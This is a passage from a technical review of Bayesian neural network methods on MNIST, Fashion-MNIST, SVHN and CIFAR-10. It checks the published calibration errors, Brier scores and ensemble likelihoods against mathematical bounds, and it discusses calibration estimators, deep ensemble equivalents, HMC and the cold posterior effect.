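Tuning is a likely reason for IVON's poor results. On each of the four datasets, Fadel and colleagues searched a grid for both methods. VIKING's grid had two batch sizes, two lengths of warm-up, two learning rates, three values of the KL weight $\beta$ and three amounts of fresh noise in the projections:

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 72$$

For IVON they searched three batch sizes, two training lengths and two learning rates:

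$$3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

The range of the grid matters more than the number of combinations in it. On every dataset, the best IVON setting had the smallest batch size in the grid (16), the longest training (100 epochs) and the higher learning rate (0.001). When the best setting is in a corner of the grid, better settings often lie outside it. Fadel and colleagues trained a larger ResNet with IVON on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, using a learning rate of 0.1, which is a hundred times the highest rate in the grid for the small ResNet.

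A rough calculation shows why a learning rate of 0.001 may be too low for IVON. IVON divides each gradient by its curvature estimate plus the weight decay. Fadel and colleagues started the estimate at 1, so the early steps were about 0.001 times the gradient. SGD at the rate of 0.1 in *Bayes without Underfitting* takes steps a hundred times larger for the same gradient, before momentum adds to them. IVON's steps grow if the estimate shrinks during training, but its ResNets may still have been far from fully trained after 100 epochs. Incomplete training would explain both the low confidence and the poor NLL.

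Some of VIKING's best settings were also at the edge of its search grid. The best learning rate was the lower of the two on all four datasets, and the best $\beta$ on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was the smallest of the three. A wider search might therefore have improved both methods, so VIKING's large lead over IVON on the colour datasets is weak evidence that it is the better method. The greyscale results are more informative, because there IVON matched or beat VIKING on NLL with a sixth as many settings to choose from.

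Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), another baseline, had similar trouble with the larger network. It adds random noise to every step of SGD, so that over a long enough run it samples sets of weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Fadel and colleagues ran it for 300 epochs, discarded the first 50 and then saved one network every 50 epochs. On Fashion-MNIST its NLL was 0.316, lower than any method in the table above. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 49.5% and its NLL was 2.409, again worse than giving all ten classes equal probability. They suggest SGLD needed many more steps or better settings. Because the run was stopped early, the CIFAR-10 score doesn't show how well the method would do with enough time.

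### The ensemble's NLL breaks a bound

By Jensen's inequality, an ensemble's NLL and mean confidence are never higher than the averages for its members. Fadel and colleagues trained the five members using the best settings from their MAP experiments and new random seeds, so the members should resemble the MAP runs. The ensemble's values should therefore be no higher than MAP's in either half of this table, where exceptions are in bold.

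| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, MAP | 0.070 ± 0.005 | 0.410 ± 0.010 | 0.201 ± 0.014 | 0.536 ± 0.055 |
| NLL, ensemble | **0.078** | **0.670** | **0.231** | 0.486 |
| Mean confidence, MAP | 99.6% | 94.2% | 96.3% | 86.9% |
| Mean confidence, ensemble | 98.9% | 91.3% | 95.5% | **89.1%** |

Every dataset has an exception. Those on MNIST and SVHN are small, about one and a half to two times the standard deviation between MAP runs, and could be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble's NLL of 0.670 is 26 standard deviations above the MAP average of 0.410. An ensemble's NLL can't exceed the average of its members, so these members must have averaged at least 0.670. On CIFAR-10, the NLL looks normal, but the confidence seems too high. The members must have been at least 89.1% confident on average, while the MAP runs averaged 86.9% with a standard deviation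 of 0.3 points.

One failed network could not have caused the ensemble's NLL of 0.670 on Fashion-MNIST. The average of five probabilities is at least four fifths of the average of any four of them, so adding a fifth network can raise the NLL by at most $\ln(5/4) = 0.223$. If the other four resembled the MAP runs, the ensemble's NLL would be at most $0.410 + 0.223 = 0.633$. Two failed networks could produce 0.670, but they would normally have lowered the ensemble's accuracy or confidence, and both are about 91%.

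A different way of averaging wouldn't explain the Fashion-MNIST NLL either. NLL is also convex in the logits, so an ensemble that averages logits instead of probabilities still can't have a higher NLL than the mean of its members' NLLs, and reporting the members' mean NLL would only equal that limit. The limit on confidence may not hold when logits are averaged, because averaging them can raise confidence, as in the SWA example with logits of 0 and 4. Averaging logits could therefore explain the CIFAR-10 confidence.

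If the correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images add about 0.1 to the average NLL for both MAP and the ensemble, the remaining 0.31 for MAP comes from the 11.7% of images it misclassifies. Each of these has an NLL of about 2.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.07 for the true class. The ensemble's remaining 0.57 comes from the 9% of images it misclassifies, each with an NLL of about 6.3, or a probability of 0.002. Since this is an average over five networks, none of them gave the true class a probability above 0.01. The ensemble's mistakes are much more extreme than those of a single MAP network, even though averaging should have softened them.

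The ensemble members may have trained for longer than the networks in the MAP row. Guo and colleagues found that longer training can raise accuracy, confidence and NLL together, which would fit the high NLL on Fashion-MNIST, the high confidence on CIFAR-10 and the ensemble's high accuracy on all four datasets. The members could have trained for longer even with identical settings if the MAP scores came from an earlier checkpoint, chosen on validation data, and the ensemble used the final weights. An error in the NLL calculation is also possible, but it would not explain the high confidence on CIFAR-10. Scores for the individual members would distinguish between these explanations, but Fadel and colleagues do not report them.

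Until someone resolves this, the ensemble's NLL figures cannot be used to show that ensembles give poor probabilities or to rank the ensemble against VIKING. If the members had matched the MAP runs, the ensemble's NLL would have been at most 0.070, 0.410, 0.201 and 0.536 on the four datasets. VIKING's NLL is below all four limits, but the ensemble's could have been lower than VIKING's.

### The ensemble's accuracy

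A mistake in calculating NLL would not affect accuracy. The ensemble is more accurate than VIKING by 0.1 points on MNIST, 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 on SVHN and 4.2 on CIFAR-10. It is also more accurate than every copied row, and it beats last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points. Fadel and colleagues report these results in an appendix and acknowledge that the ensemble predicts best.

How much of this comes from averaging is less clear. On CIFAR-10 the error rate is 17.6% for MAP and 8.1% for the ensemble. Suppose that five networks each had the MAP error rate and made their mistakes completely independently. A majority vote would be wrong only if at least three of them were wrong on the same image, which would happen on about 4.1% of images:

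$$10(0.176)^3(0.824)^2 + 5(0.176)^4(0.824) + (0.176)^5 \approx 0.041$$

If the ensemble members all made the same mistakes, voting would leave the error at 17.6%. The ensemble's 8.1% is about 70% of the way from identical mistakes to independent ones. That is a large reduction for networks that share an architecture and a training set, since some images are hard for all of them. More likely, the members were better than the MAP runs to begin with, as their confidence suggests. If they were about as accurate as the MAP network in *Bayes without Underfitting*, averaging would have improved accuracy by around 2.5 points instead of 9.5.

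The ensemble's lead over VIKING probably didn't require more computing. Fadel and colleagues estimate that their 300 epochs of SGLD correspond roughly to 50 epochs of VIKING's ELBO training. That is enough computing to train five ordinary networks for 60 epochs each. VIKING can save memory by storing only one set of central weights and two variances and drawing new samples when it predicts, but each new sample requires further projections, which slows prediction.

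## Can the published calibration errors be trusted?

On MNIST, SWAG classifies 98.2% of the test images correctly, and its mean confidence is also 98.2%. Yet the results table of Fadel and colleagues gives it an ECE of 0.788, which would mean that confidence and accuracy typically differ by 79 percentage points. No binning of these predictions can produce that value. A calculation from accuracy and mean confidence shows that about half the ECEs in the table are impossible. The same calculation rules out every ECE that *Bayes without Underfitting* reports for these four datasets.

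### Two limits on ECE

Let $a$ be the accuracy and $c$ the mean confidence over the whole test set. Whatever the bins,

$$|a - c| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; (1-a) + (1-c)$$

Write $w_b$ for the share of images in bin $b$. The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel in a sum but not in a sum of absolute values:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_b w_b\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| = |a - c|$$

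For the upper limit, rewrite the gap in each bin as the difference between $1-\text{acc}(b)$ and $1-\text{conf}(b)$. Neither number is negative, so their difference is at most their sum:

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \sum_b w_b\,\bigl[(1-\text{acc}(b)) + (1-\text{conf}(b))\bigr] = (1-a) + (1-c)$$

For SWAG on MNIST, the upper limit is $0.018 + 0.018 = 0.036$. A classifier that is nearly always right and nearly always confident can be only slightly miscalibrated. Both limits also hold for averages over several training runs, and rounding to three decimals can shift the comparison by only about 0.0015.

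Each cell below gives the range of ECE values that the accuracy and confidence allow, followed by the ECE that Fadel and colleagues reported. Reported values outside the range are in bold.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.010–0.018; **0.247** | 0.059–0.175; 0.153 | 0.016–0.090; 0.055 | 0.045–0.307; 0.075 |
| VIKING | 0.001–0.017; **0.096** | 0.028–0.172; 0.075 | 0.004–0.076; 0.028 | 0.016–0.230; 0.041 |
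| IVON | 0.001–0.021; **0.077** | 0.029–0.177; 0.073 | 0.055–0.169; 0.082 | 0.072–0.402; 0.086 |
| SGLD | 0.015–0.035; **0.067** | 0.000–0.202; 0.026 | 0.320–0.924; 0.321 | 0.150–1.160; 0.153 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.003–0.019; **0.116** | 0.003–0.177; 0.052 | 0.010–0.080; 0.051 | 0.028–0.190; 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.000–0.036; **0.788** | 0.033–0.171; **0.725** | 0.050–0.156; **0.745** | 0.049–0.221; **0.694** |
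| Last-layer Laplace | 0.002–0.048; **0.784** | 0.035–0.173; **0.727** | 0.003–0.111; **0.740** | 0.050–0.162; **0.704** |
| Loss-projected posterior | 0.136–0.238; **0.666** | 0.127–0.385; **0.617** | 0.001–0.103; **0.734** | 0.154–0.444; **0.559** |

Of the 32 published calibration errors, 17 are too high, including all those for MNIST and all those for the three methods whose results come from the earlier paper. The other 15 fit, as do three further results for Imagenette.

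These ranges assume that the column headed "Conf." holds the mean confidence. A looser check avoids that column. Since $-\ln p \ge 1 - p$, and the confidence is never below the probability of the true class, $1 - c$ can't exceed the NLL. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; (1 - a) + \text{NLL}$$

For SWAG on MNIST this gives $0.018 + 0.064 = 0.082$, still about a tenth of the printed value. Thirteen of the 17 impossible values also fail this check, so a misread confidence column can't explain all 17.

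### The Brier scores are impossible too

*Bayes without Underfitting* reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) for six methods on four datasets, and all 24 exceed their upper limits. The same table also reports Brier scores, which have a similar limit.

Suppose the network gives its predicted class a probability of $c_i$ on image $i$. If the prediction is right, the true class contributes $(1-c_i)^2$ to the Brier score. The other classes share a probability of $1-c_i$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-c_i)^2$. The image therefore costs at most $2(1-c_i)^2$, which is no more than $2(1-c_i)$. If the prediction is wrong, the image costs at most 2. Averaging over the test set gives

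$$\text{Brier} \;\le\; 2\,\bigl[(1-a) + (1-c)\bigr]$$

| Method and dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Highest possible Brier score | Printed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, MNIST | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.084 | 1.775 |
| MAP, Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 93.8% | 0.330 | 1.713 |
| MAP, SVHN | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.204 | 1.691 |
| MAP, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.308 | 1.698 |
| Loss-projected posterior, CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 70.1% | 0.888 | 1.387 |

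All 24 Brier scores are above their limits. They are also far worse than 0.90, the score a network would get by assigning every class a probability of 0.1. A different convention doesn't explain the high scores, since dividing by the number of classes would make them smaller.

### Possible causes

Neither paper explains these values. The Brier scores are close to what one would get by scoring the predictions against labels unrelated to the images. This could happen if, for example, a program reshuffled the test set between making the predictions and reading the labels.

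With ten equally common classes, a label unrelated to the prediction has an average predicted probability of 0.1. The expected Brier score is then 0.8 plus the average of $\sum_k p_k^2$, and that average lies between $c^2$ and $c$. For the MAP network on MNIST, the result must be between 1.762 and 1.781, and the printed score is 1.775. Of the 18 scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test classes are equal or nearly equal in size, 16 fall within the ranges calculated this way. The other two, for MAP and the projected posterior on CIFAR-10, are only 0.008 below their ranges. They may be copying errors, because both methods have the same Brier score, ECE and standard deviations as the diagonal Laplace approximation, whose accuracy is two points lower.

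The maximum calibration errors are also consistent with mismatched labels. If the labels were unrelated to the inputs, predictions made with almost full confidence would be right about 10% of the time, a gap of about 0.9. Of the 24 printed values, 23 are between 0.87 and 0.91. The ECEs do not fit, because at 10% accuracy the MAP network on MNIST would have an ECE of at least $0.981 - 0.1 = 0.881$, and the printed value is 0.787. Mismatched labels are therefore at best part of the explanation.

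Accuracy and NLL could still be correct. If unrelated labels had affected them, accuracy would be around 10% and NLL would be very high. The paper's ImageNet results also satisfy both limits. The MAP network's ECE on ImageNet is 0.136, within its range of 0.100 to 0.648, and its Brier score is 0.407, below its limit of 1.296.

The results that Fadel and colleagues produced themselves need a different explanation, since only those for MNIST are impossible. They may have calculated ECE as a plain average over bins, ignoring how many images each bin holds. Such an average can exceed the upper limit, and it would be most inflated on MNIST, where few images fall outside the top bin. But a plain average over $B$ bins is at least $1/B$ of the maximum calibration error. On Fashion-MNIST, SGLD has an ECE of 0.026 and a maximum calibration error of 0.734, which would require at least 28 bins, and researchers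 usually use 10 to 20. If Fadel and colleagues used plain averages on MNIST, they probably calculated ECE differently on Fashion-MNIST.

Both teams released their code, so someone could recompute the calibration errors from saved predictions. The cause will remain unknown until someone does so or a corrected table appears.

### What accuracy and confidence still show

The allowed ranges are sometimes narrow enough to rank two methods without any printed ECE. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, the true ECE on MNIST must be at least 0.136 for the loss-projected posterior and at most 0.042 for MAP, so the loss-projected posterior is worse calibrated. The paper concludes that it improves calibration, and the printed ECE on MNIST is lower for it than for MAP (0.666 against 0.787). On CIFAR-10, the true ECE is at least 0.154 for the loss-projected posterior and at most 0.154 for MAP, so the loss-projected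 posterior can't be better calibrated there. The ranges overlap on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so they don't show which method is better calibrated on those datasets.

The paper argues that the method improves calibration because it preserves the probability of the true class, and so lowers confidence mainly on misclassified images. The guarantee that it preserves this probability applies to the training images. On the MNIST test set, mean confidence fell to 81.3%, while accuracy was 94.9%. Even if confidence was only 10% on every misclassified image, it averaged no more than 85.1% on the correctly classified ones. The method must therefore have made the network much less confident about images it classified correctly.

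Fadel and colleagues describe VIKING as particularly well calibrated on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the usable results support this. Its ECE is 0.028 on SVHN, against 0.051 for the ensemble and 0.055 for MAP. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.041, against 0.064 and 0.075. SWAG can't have done better on either dataset, since its ECE must be at least 0.050 on SVHN and 0.049 on CIFAR-10. Last-layer Laplace can't have beaten VIKING on CIFAR-10, where its minimum is 0.050, but it might have on SVHN, where its range starts at 0.003. (Both of these methods started from different trained networks, so the comparison is partly between networks.)

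The appendix also says that VIKING outperforms SGLD and deep ensembles on calibration. But on Fashion-MNIST, VIKING has the worst printed ECE of the three, at 0.075, compared with 0.052 for the ensemble and 0.026 for SGLD. On MNIST, none of the printed values is usable, and the allowed ranges for VIKING, IVON, MAP, SWAG, last-layer Laplace and the ensemble all overlap.

### One set of predictions, many ECEs

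An ECE that satisfies both limits can still depend heavily on the number of bins used to calculate it. Gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin, as in the ten-image example, so splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. The earlier network is right on 90% of its images whether its confidence is 99% or 80%. With half the images at each level, one bin gives an ECE of 0.005, and two bins, one for each level, give 0.095.

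Using too many bins makes ECE overestimate the calibration error. With one image per bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for a correct prediction made at 90% confidence and 0.9 for a wrong one. A network that always has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would be $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

The calibration error also depends on where the bins are placed. The TorchMetrics documentation for *calibration error* describes bins of equal width between 0 and 1. With ten classes, confidence is never below 0.1, so the lowest bins stay empty. On MNIST, nearly all images land in the top bin, which with 15 bins groups confidences of 0.94 and 0.9999 together. Equal-mass binning instead puts the same number of images in every bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) attributes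 this scheme to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). With 10,000 images and 15 bins, each bin gets about 667 images, so the boundaries are closest together near full confidence, where most of the predictions are.

With equal-width bins, the weights can change the result greatly. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 images are in the top bin, with a gap of 0.002, and four other bins hold 25 images each, with gaps of 0.2. The standard ECE, which weights each gap by the bin's share of the images, is 0.004, but a plain average of the five gaps is 0.160. TorchMetrics uses the weighted version. In the SWAG paper, Maddox and colleagues describe splitting the test images into 20 bins by confidence and averaging the gaps over all bins. They don't mention weights, so read literally, this is a plain average. The two averages would be the same if their bins held equal numbers of images, but their description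 doesn't make clear which kind of bin they used.

Finally, ECE usually covers only the predicted class, whereas *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* defines calibration for every class. By that definition, images given a 5% probability of being a truck should be trucks 5% of the time, even if the network predicts "ship". This is a stricter requirement, but averaging the error over classes can make it look smaller. Model A from earlier is 95% accurate and always 99.5% confident, so its ordinary ECE is 0.045. If the ten classes are equally common and its mistakes are spread evenly, the gap for any one class is 0.045 on the tenth of the images where the model predicts that class, and 0.005 on the rest. The class-wise average is therefore $0.1 \times 0.045 + 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.009$, a fifth of the ordinary ECE.

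### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated network

Even with sensible bins, a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If 500 predictions each have a 65% chance of being right, the number of correct ones will rarely be exactly 325. ECE uses the absolute value of each deviation, so deviations in either direction increase it.

In a bin with $n_b$ images and confidence $p_b$, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)/n_b}$. The average absolute deviation of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. Weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ images gives

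$$\mathbb E[\text{ECE}] \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_b \sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

Here is an invented network that is perfectly calibrated and 89.7% accurate, about as accurate as the better single networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison, with 10,000 test images:

| Confidence | Images | Average gap from chance alone | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
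| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 0.0131 | 0.0009 |
| 0.65 | 500 | 0.0170 | 0.0009 |
| 0.55 | 500 | 0.0178 | 0.0009 |
| 0.45 | 300 | 0.0229 | 0.0007 |

The expected ECE is about 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.0016 across test sets. Splitting every bin into four would double the expected ECE to 0.010. Keeping the original six bins but using only 1,000 images would raise it to 0.016.

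Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation. They fitted a distribution to the confidences of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, generated outcomes for which those confidences were perfectly calibrated, and calculated the ECE for a million samples of 200 images. The true calibration error was zero, but the measured errors were consistently large. They found that the bias is strongest for perfectly calibrated models. If a bin's real gap is zero, any chance deviation makes the measured gap bigger, whereas deviations from a large real gap increase it about as often as they reduce it and cancel on average.

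Binning can also make the measured calibration error too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin cancel. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the size of the test set and also depends on the network's confidences and how miscalibrated it is. Therefore, no fixed number of bins is right for every method in a table.

An upward bias of about 0.005 matters little for the usable ECEs of Fadel and colleagues on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which are all at least 0.028. It matters much more after temperature scaling, which left the five CIFAR-10 networks of Guo and colleagues with ECEs between 0.0033 and 0.0093. A perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE close to the lowest of these when measured on 10,000 images, so the lowest values are little evidence of which network is better calibrated.

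Anyone with a network's saved predictions can estimate this baseline for that network by randomly marking each prediction right or wrong, with the probability of "right" equal to the prediction's confidence, and then calculating the ECE with the same bins. Repeating this many times shows the range of ECEs that chance alone would produce.

### Better estimators

Roelofs and colleagues recommend choosing the number of bins from the data. They assume that a reasonable classifier's accuracy rises with its confidence, so if a bin has lower accuracy than its less confident neighbour, the drop is probably due to chance. Their method starts with two bins, adds one at a time, and uses the last number before such a drop appears. On distributions fitted to real networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this was less biased than the standard calculation. They averaged the squared gaps between confidence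 and accuracy and took the square root, which gives large gaps more influence, so their values are not directly comparable with the ECEs above.

The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method someone would use. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods, including temperature scaling, on each of ten trained networks. For three of the networks, the best method according to the standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins differed from the best according to their own measure.

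Another approach in their comparison subtracts the expected contribution of chance. This is easy for squared gaps, because chance adds the variance of the bin's accuracy to the true squared gap. For example, a bin of 500 images with a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.67 has a squared gap of 0.00040, and the estimated variance of its accuracy is $0.67 \times 0.33/499 = 0.00044$. The corrected value is slightly below zero, so this bin provides no evidence of miscalibration.

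A variational estimator turns the measurement into an optimisation problem. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, let $\kappa$ be the confidence, and let $r(\kappa)$ be the true accuracy at that confidence. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\bigl|\kappa - r(\kappa)\bigr| = \max_{-1 \le s(\kappa) \le 1} \mathbb E\bigl[s(\kappa)\,(\kappa - y)\bigr]$$

The best $s$ is $+1$ at confidences where the network is overconfident and $-1$ where it is underconfident. In practice one learns $s$ from half of the images and calculates the average on the other half. Chance deviations in the second half can't influence the choice of $s$, so they average out. The expected result is never above the true calibration error, and for a perfectly calibrated network it is zero instead of 0.005. But a poorly chosen $s$ misses some of the miscalibration.

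The simplest choice for an overconfident network is $s = 1$ everywhere, which requires no fitting or bins. The estimate is then mean confidence minus accuracy. For last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10, it is $0.944 - 0.894 = 0.050$, compared with the printed ECE of 0.704.

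## What have the larger CIFAR-10 studies found?

Several groups have compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using networks that classify 93% to 97% of the test images correctly, far more than the small networks in the four-dataset comparisons do. SWAG usually predicts better than one ordinary network, but a large enough ensemble of ordinary networks outperforms it. The studies also suggest why adding a Gaussian around each ensemble member stops helping.

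### How much of SWAG's gain comes from its centre

In 2019, Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG on VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and WideResNet-28-10, a wide network with 28 layers. They trained each network for 300 epochs, collected weights once per epoch after epoch 160, and averaged 30 samples per image. The CIFAR-10 NLLs below are means over three runs.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet-28-10 |
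|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.3285 | 0.1814 | 0.1294 |
| SWA (averaged weights, one pass) | 0.2621 | 0.1450 | 0.1075 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.2481 | 0.1347 | **0.1064** |
| Laplace, Kronecker version | 0.2252 | 0.1471 | 0.1210 |
| SWAG | 0.2016 | **0.1232** | 0.1122 |
| Averaged predictions of the SGD snapshots | **0.1881** | 0.1312 | 0.1855 |

SWAG beats ordinary training on all three networks but has the lowest NLL on only one. Much of its gain comes from moving the centre of the Gaussian to the averaged weights. SWA alone achieves 52% of SWAG's improvement over ordinary training on VGG-16 and 63% on PreResNet-164. On the WideResNet, SWA has a lower NLL than SWAG, so sampling around the centre made the predictions slightly worse. SWA and SWAG differ in accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points on any network.

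The last row shows the result of averaging the predictions of the networks that SGD visited while SWAG was collecting weights. This has the lowest NLL on VGG-16 but is worse than ordinary training on the WideResNet. A high constant learning rate leaves each snapshot noisy, and averaging makes up for the noise on VGG-16 but not on the WideResNet.

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with independently trained ensembles only on CIFAR-100. With PreResNet-164, one SWAG model had an NLL of 0.660, an ensemble of three ordinary networks had 0.692, and an ensemble of five had 0.648. An ensemble of three SWAG models had 0.618. After this result, it was natural to expect that fitting a Gaussian around each member would always improve an ensemble.

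### The deep ensemble equivalent

An NLL improvement of 0.02 is hard to interpret, because it may be large for one network and small for another. Ashukha and colleagues proposed in 2020 to express each method's performance as a number of independently trained networks. They calculate this *deep ensemble equivalent* (DEE) as follows:

1. Train many ordinary networks and measure the log-likelihood of ensembles of one, two, three and more of them, each at its best temperature.
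2. Join these points with straight lines, so that fractional ensemble sizes also have a score.
3. Measure the method of interest in the same way, using $k$ sampled networks.
4. Find the smallest ensemble size that does at least as well.

Writing CLL for the log-likelihood at the best temperature, the score is

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\left\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \text{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\right\}$$

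For example, a single ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 has an NLL of 0.150 at its best temperature, and SWAG with ten samples has an NLL of 0.139. SWAG's score is 1.5, halfway between one network and two, so a pair of networks must have an NLL of about 0.128.

Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks of each of four kinds. With 100 samples per image, the CIFAR-10 scores were:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet-28-10 |
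|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 32.6 | 17.2 | 100.0 |

One hundred passes with SWAG thus perform as well as two to five passes with separately trained networks. A Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors scored 1.6 on VGG-16 and 1.2 on the WideResNet. The two best methods in the table repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long training run. A snapshot ensemble saves the network at the end of each cycle, while cyclical SGLD also adds noise and saves three networks per cycle. Raising the learning rate lets training leave one good region of weights and find another. SWAG and variational inference stay around a single solution, and Ashukha and colleagues conclude that this limits them.

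A tiny difference in log-likelihood can change a DEE score by dozens of networks, because each extra network improves an ensemble by less than the one before. The score of 100 may also reflect a weak baseline, since Ashukha and colleagues suspect that their ordinary WideResNets needed longer training or a different learning rate schedule. They trained the ordinary networks for longer because they underfitted, but mostly kept the published settings for the other methods, so some of those methods might improve with tuning.

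They also tried a much simpler use of ten passes, running one ordinary network with test-time augmentation. At the best temperature, this gave an NLL of 0.134 on ResNet-110, compared with 0.139 for ten SWAG samples without augmentation. The two tied at 0.128 on ResNet-164. SWAG was slightly better on VGG-16 (0.171 against 0.174) and clearly better on the WideResNet (0.105 against 0.114). Comparing SWAG only with a single pass through a single network can therefore make an improvement that needs no Bayesian method look like a benefit of SWAG. Augmentation did little for ensembles of ten ordinary networks, and made them slightly worse on VGG-16 and the WideResNet.

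### A cheap approximation with good calibration

In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues compared last-layer Laplace with five other methods on CIFAR-10, using the 16-layer WideResNet-16-4. The others were the MAP network, an ensemble of five networks, SWAG, mean-field variational inference and a cyclical sampler. Last-layer Laplace had the lowest ECE and matched the MAP network's accuracy. The variational method and the sampler were less accurate than the MAP network.

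A low ECE is only modest evidence for a Bayesian method, since temperature scaling also corrects average overconfidence with very little computation. Daxberger and colleagues included temperature scaling in their experiments on other datasets but not in this comparison. They also compared many versions of Laplace on CIFAR-10. When they trained with randomly altered copies of the images, as is usual, applying Laplace after training worked well, and tuning the prior during training only matched it. Without the altered copies, tuning during training could do better. They explain that a good recipe for ordinary training with altered copies already exists, and Laplace benefits from starting with a strong network.

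### What a more exact posterior predicts

SWAG, Laplace and variational inference all approximate the posterior crudely. If one of them predicts badly, the cause could be the approximation or the posterior itself. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can help tell which, because it samples from the posterior without assuming a Gaussian shape.

HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is $L(\theta)$, the training loss including weight decay. Each round has three steps:

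1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum $r$, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Let it roll for many small steps. The slope of the loss changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compare the total energy $E = L(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old ones.

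If the simulation of the rolling ball were perfect, the energy would stay constant and HMC would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors from taking steps of finite size. Over a long enough run, HMC visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. HMC needs a lot of computation because every small step requires the slope of the loss over the whole training set, whereas ordinary training makes hundreds of updates in one pass through the data.

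Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) nevertheless ran HMC on CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* According to Jordahn and colleagues, it is the largest experiment of its kind, and some runs took more than 60 million epochs to converge. A WideResNet-16-4 ordinarily trains in about 100 epochs, so 60 million epochs would be enough to train 600,000 such networks.

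On ordinary test images, HMC predicted better than both a single network and a deep ensemble. The posterior under a simple bell-curve prior can therefore give good predictions, and at least some of the weakness of methods that need less computation comes from their approximations. However, Izmailov and colleagues trained without randomly altered images, so their comparison does not use the strongest ordinary training recipe. Jordahn and colleagues cite later researchers who question whether the HMC runs explored the whole posterior.

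### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had reported nearly the opposite in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a cheaper method than HMC, one that uses small batches. Averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than one network trained with SGD. The predictions improved greatly when they made the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, using a temperature $T$ below 1:

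$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal D) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L(\theta)}{T}\right)$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. For a Gaussian, $T$ multiplies the covariance, so $T = 0.01$ makes every standard deviation a tenth as large. (Temperature scaling is different because it doesn't change the weights.) The *cold posterior effect* is the finding that predictions are best at a temperature below 1.

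The effect is a problem for Bayesian theory. If the prior and the likelihood described the data correctly, averaging over the posterior at $T = 1$ would give the best expected NLL. A better result at a lower temperature means that the prior, the likelihood or the sampling is wrong, and researchers disagree about which.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the cause, since a bell curve over each weight can favour networks that nobody would consider plausible classifiers. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the effect to the likelihood instead. People who build image datasets keep pictures with clear labels and discard ambiguous ones. If one labeller would call an image a cat with probability $p$, then $S$ independent labellers would all call it a cat with probability $p^S$. A label that all $S$ labellers agreed on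 therefore provides as much evidence as $S$ ordinary labels, and counting it $S$ times makes the posterior colder.

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the cold posterior effect with HMC and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered images. With augmentation, a network sees many versions of each picture, but the usual formula still counts them as one observation. This makes it unclear how many observations the training set contains, so there is no longer a special reason to prefer $T = 1$.

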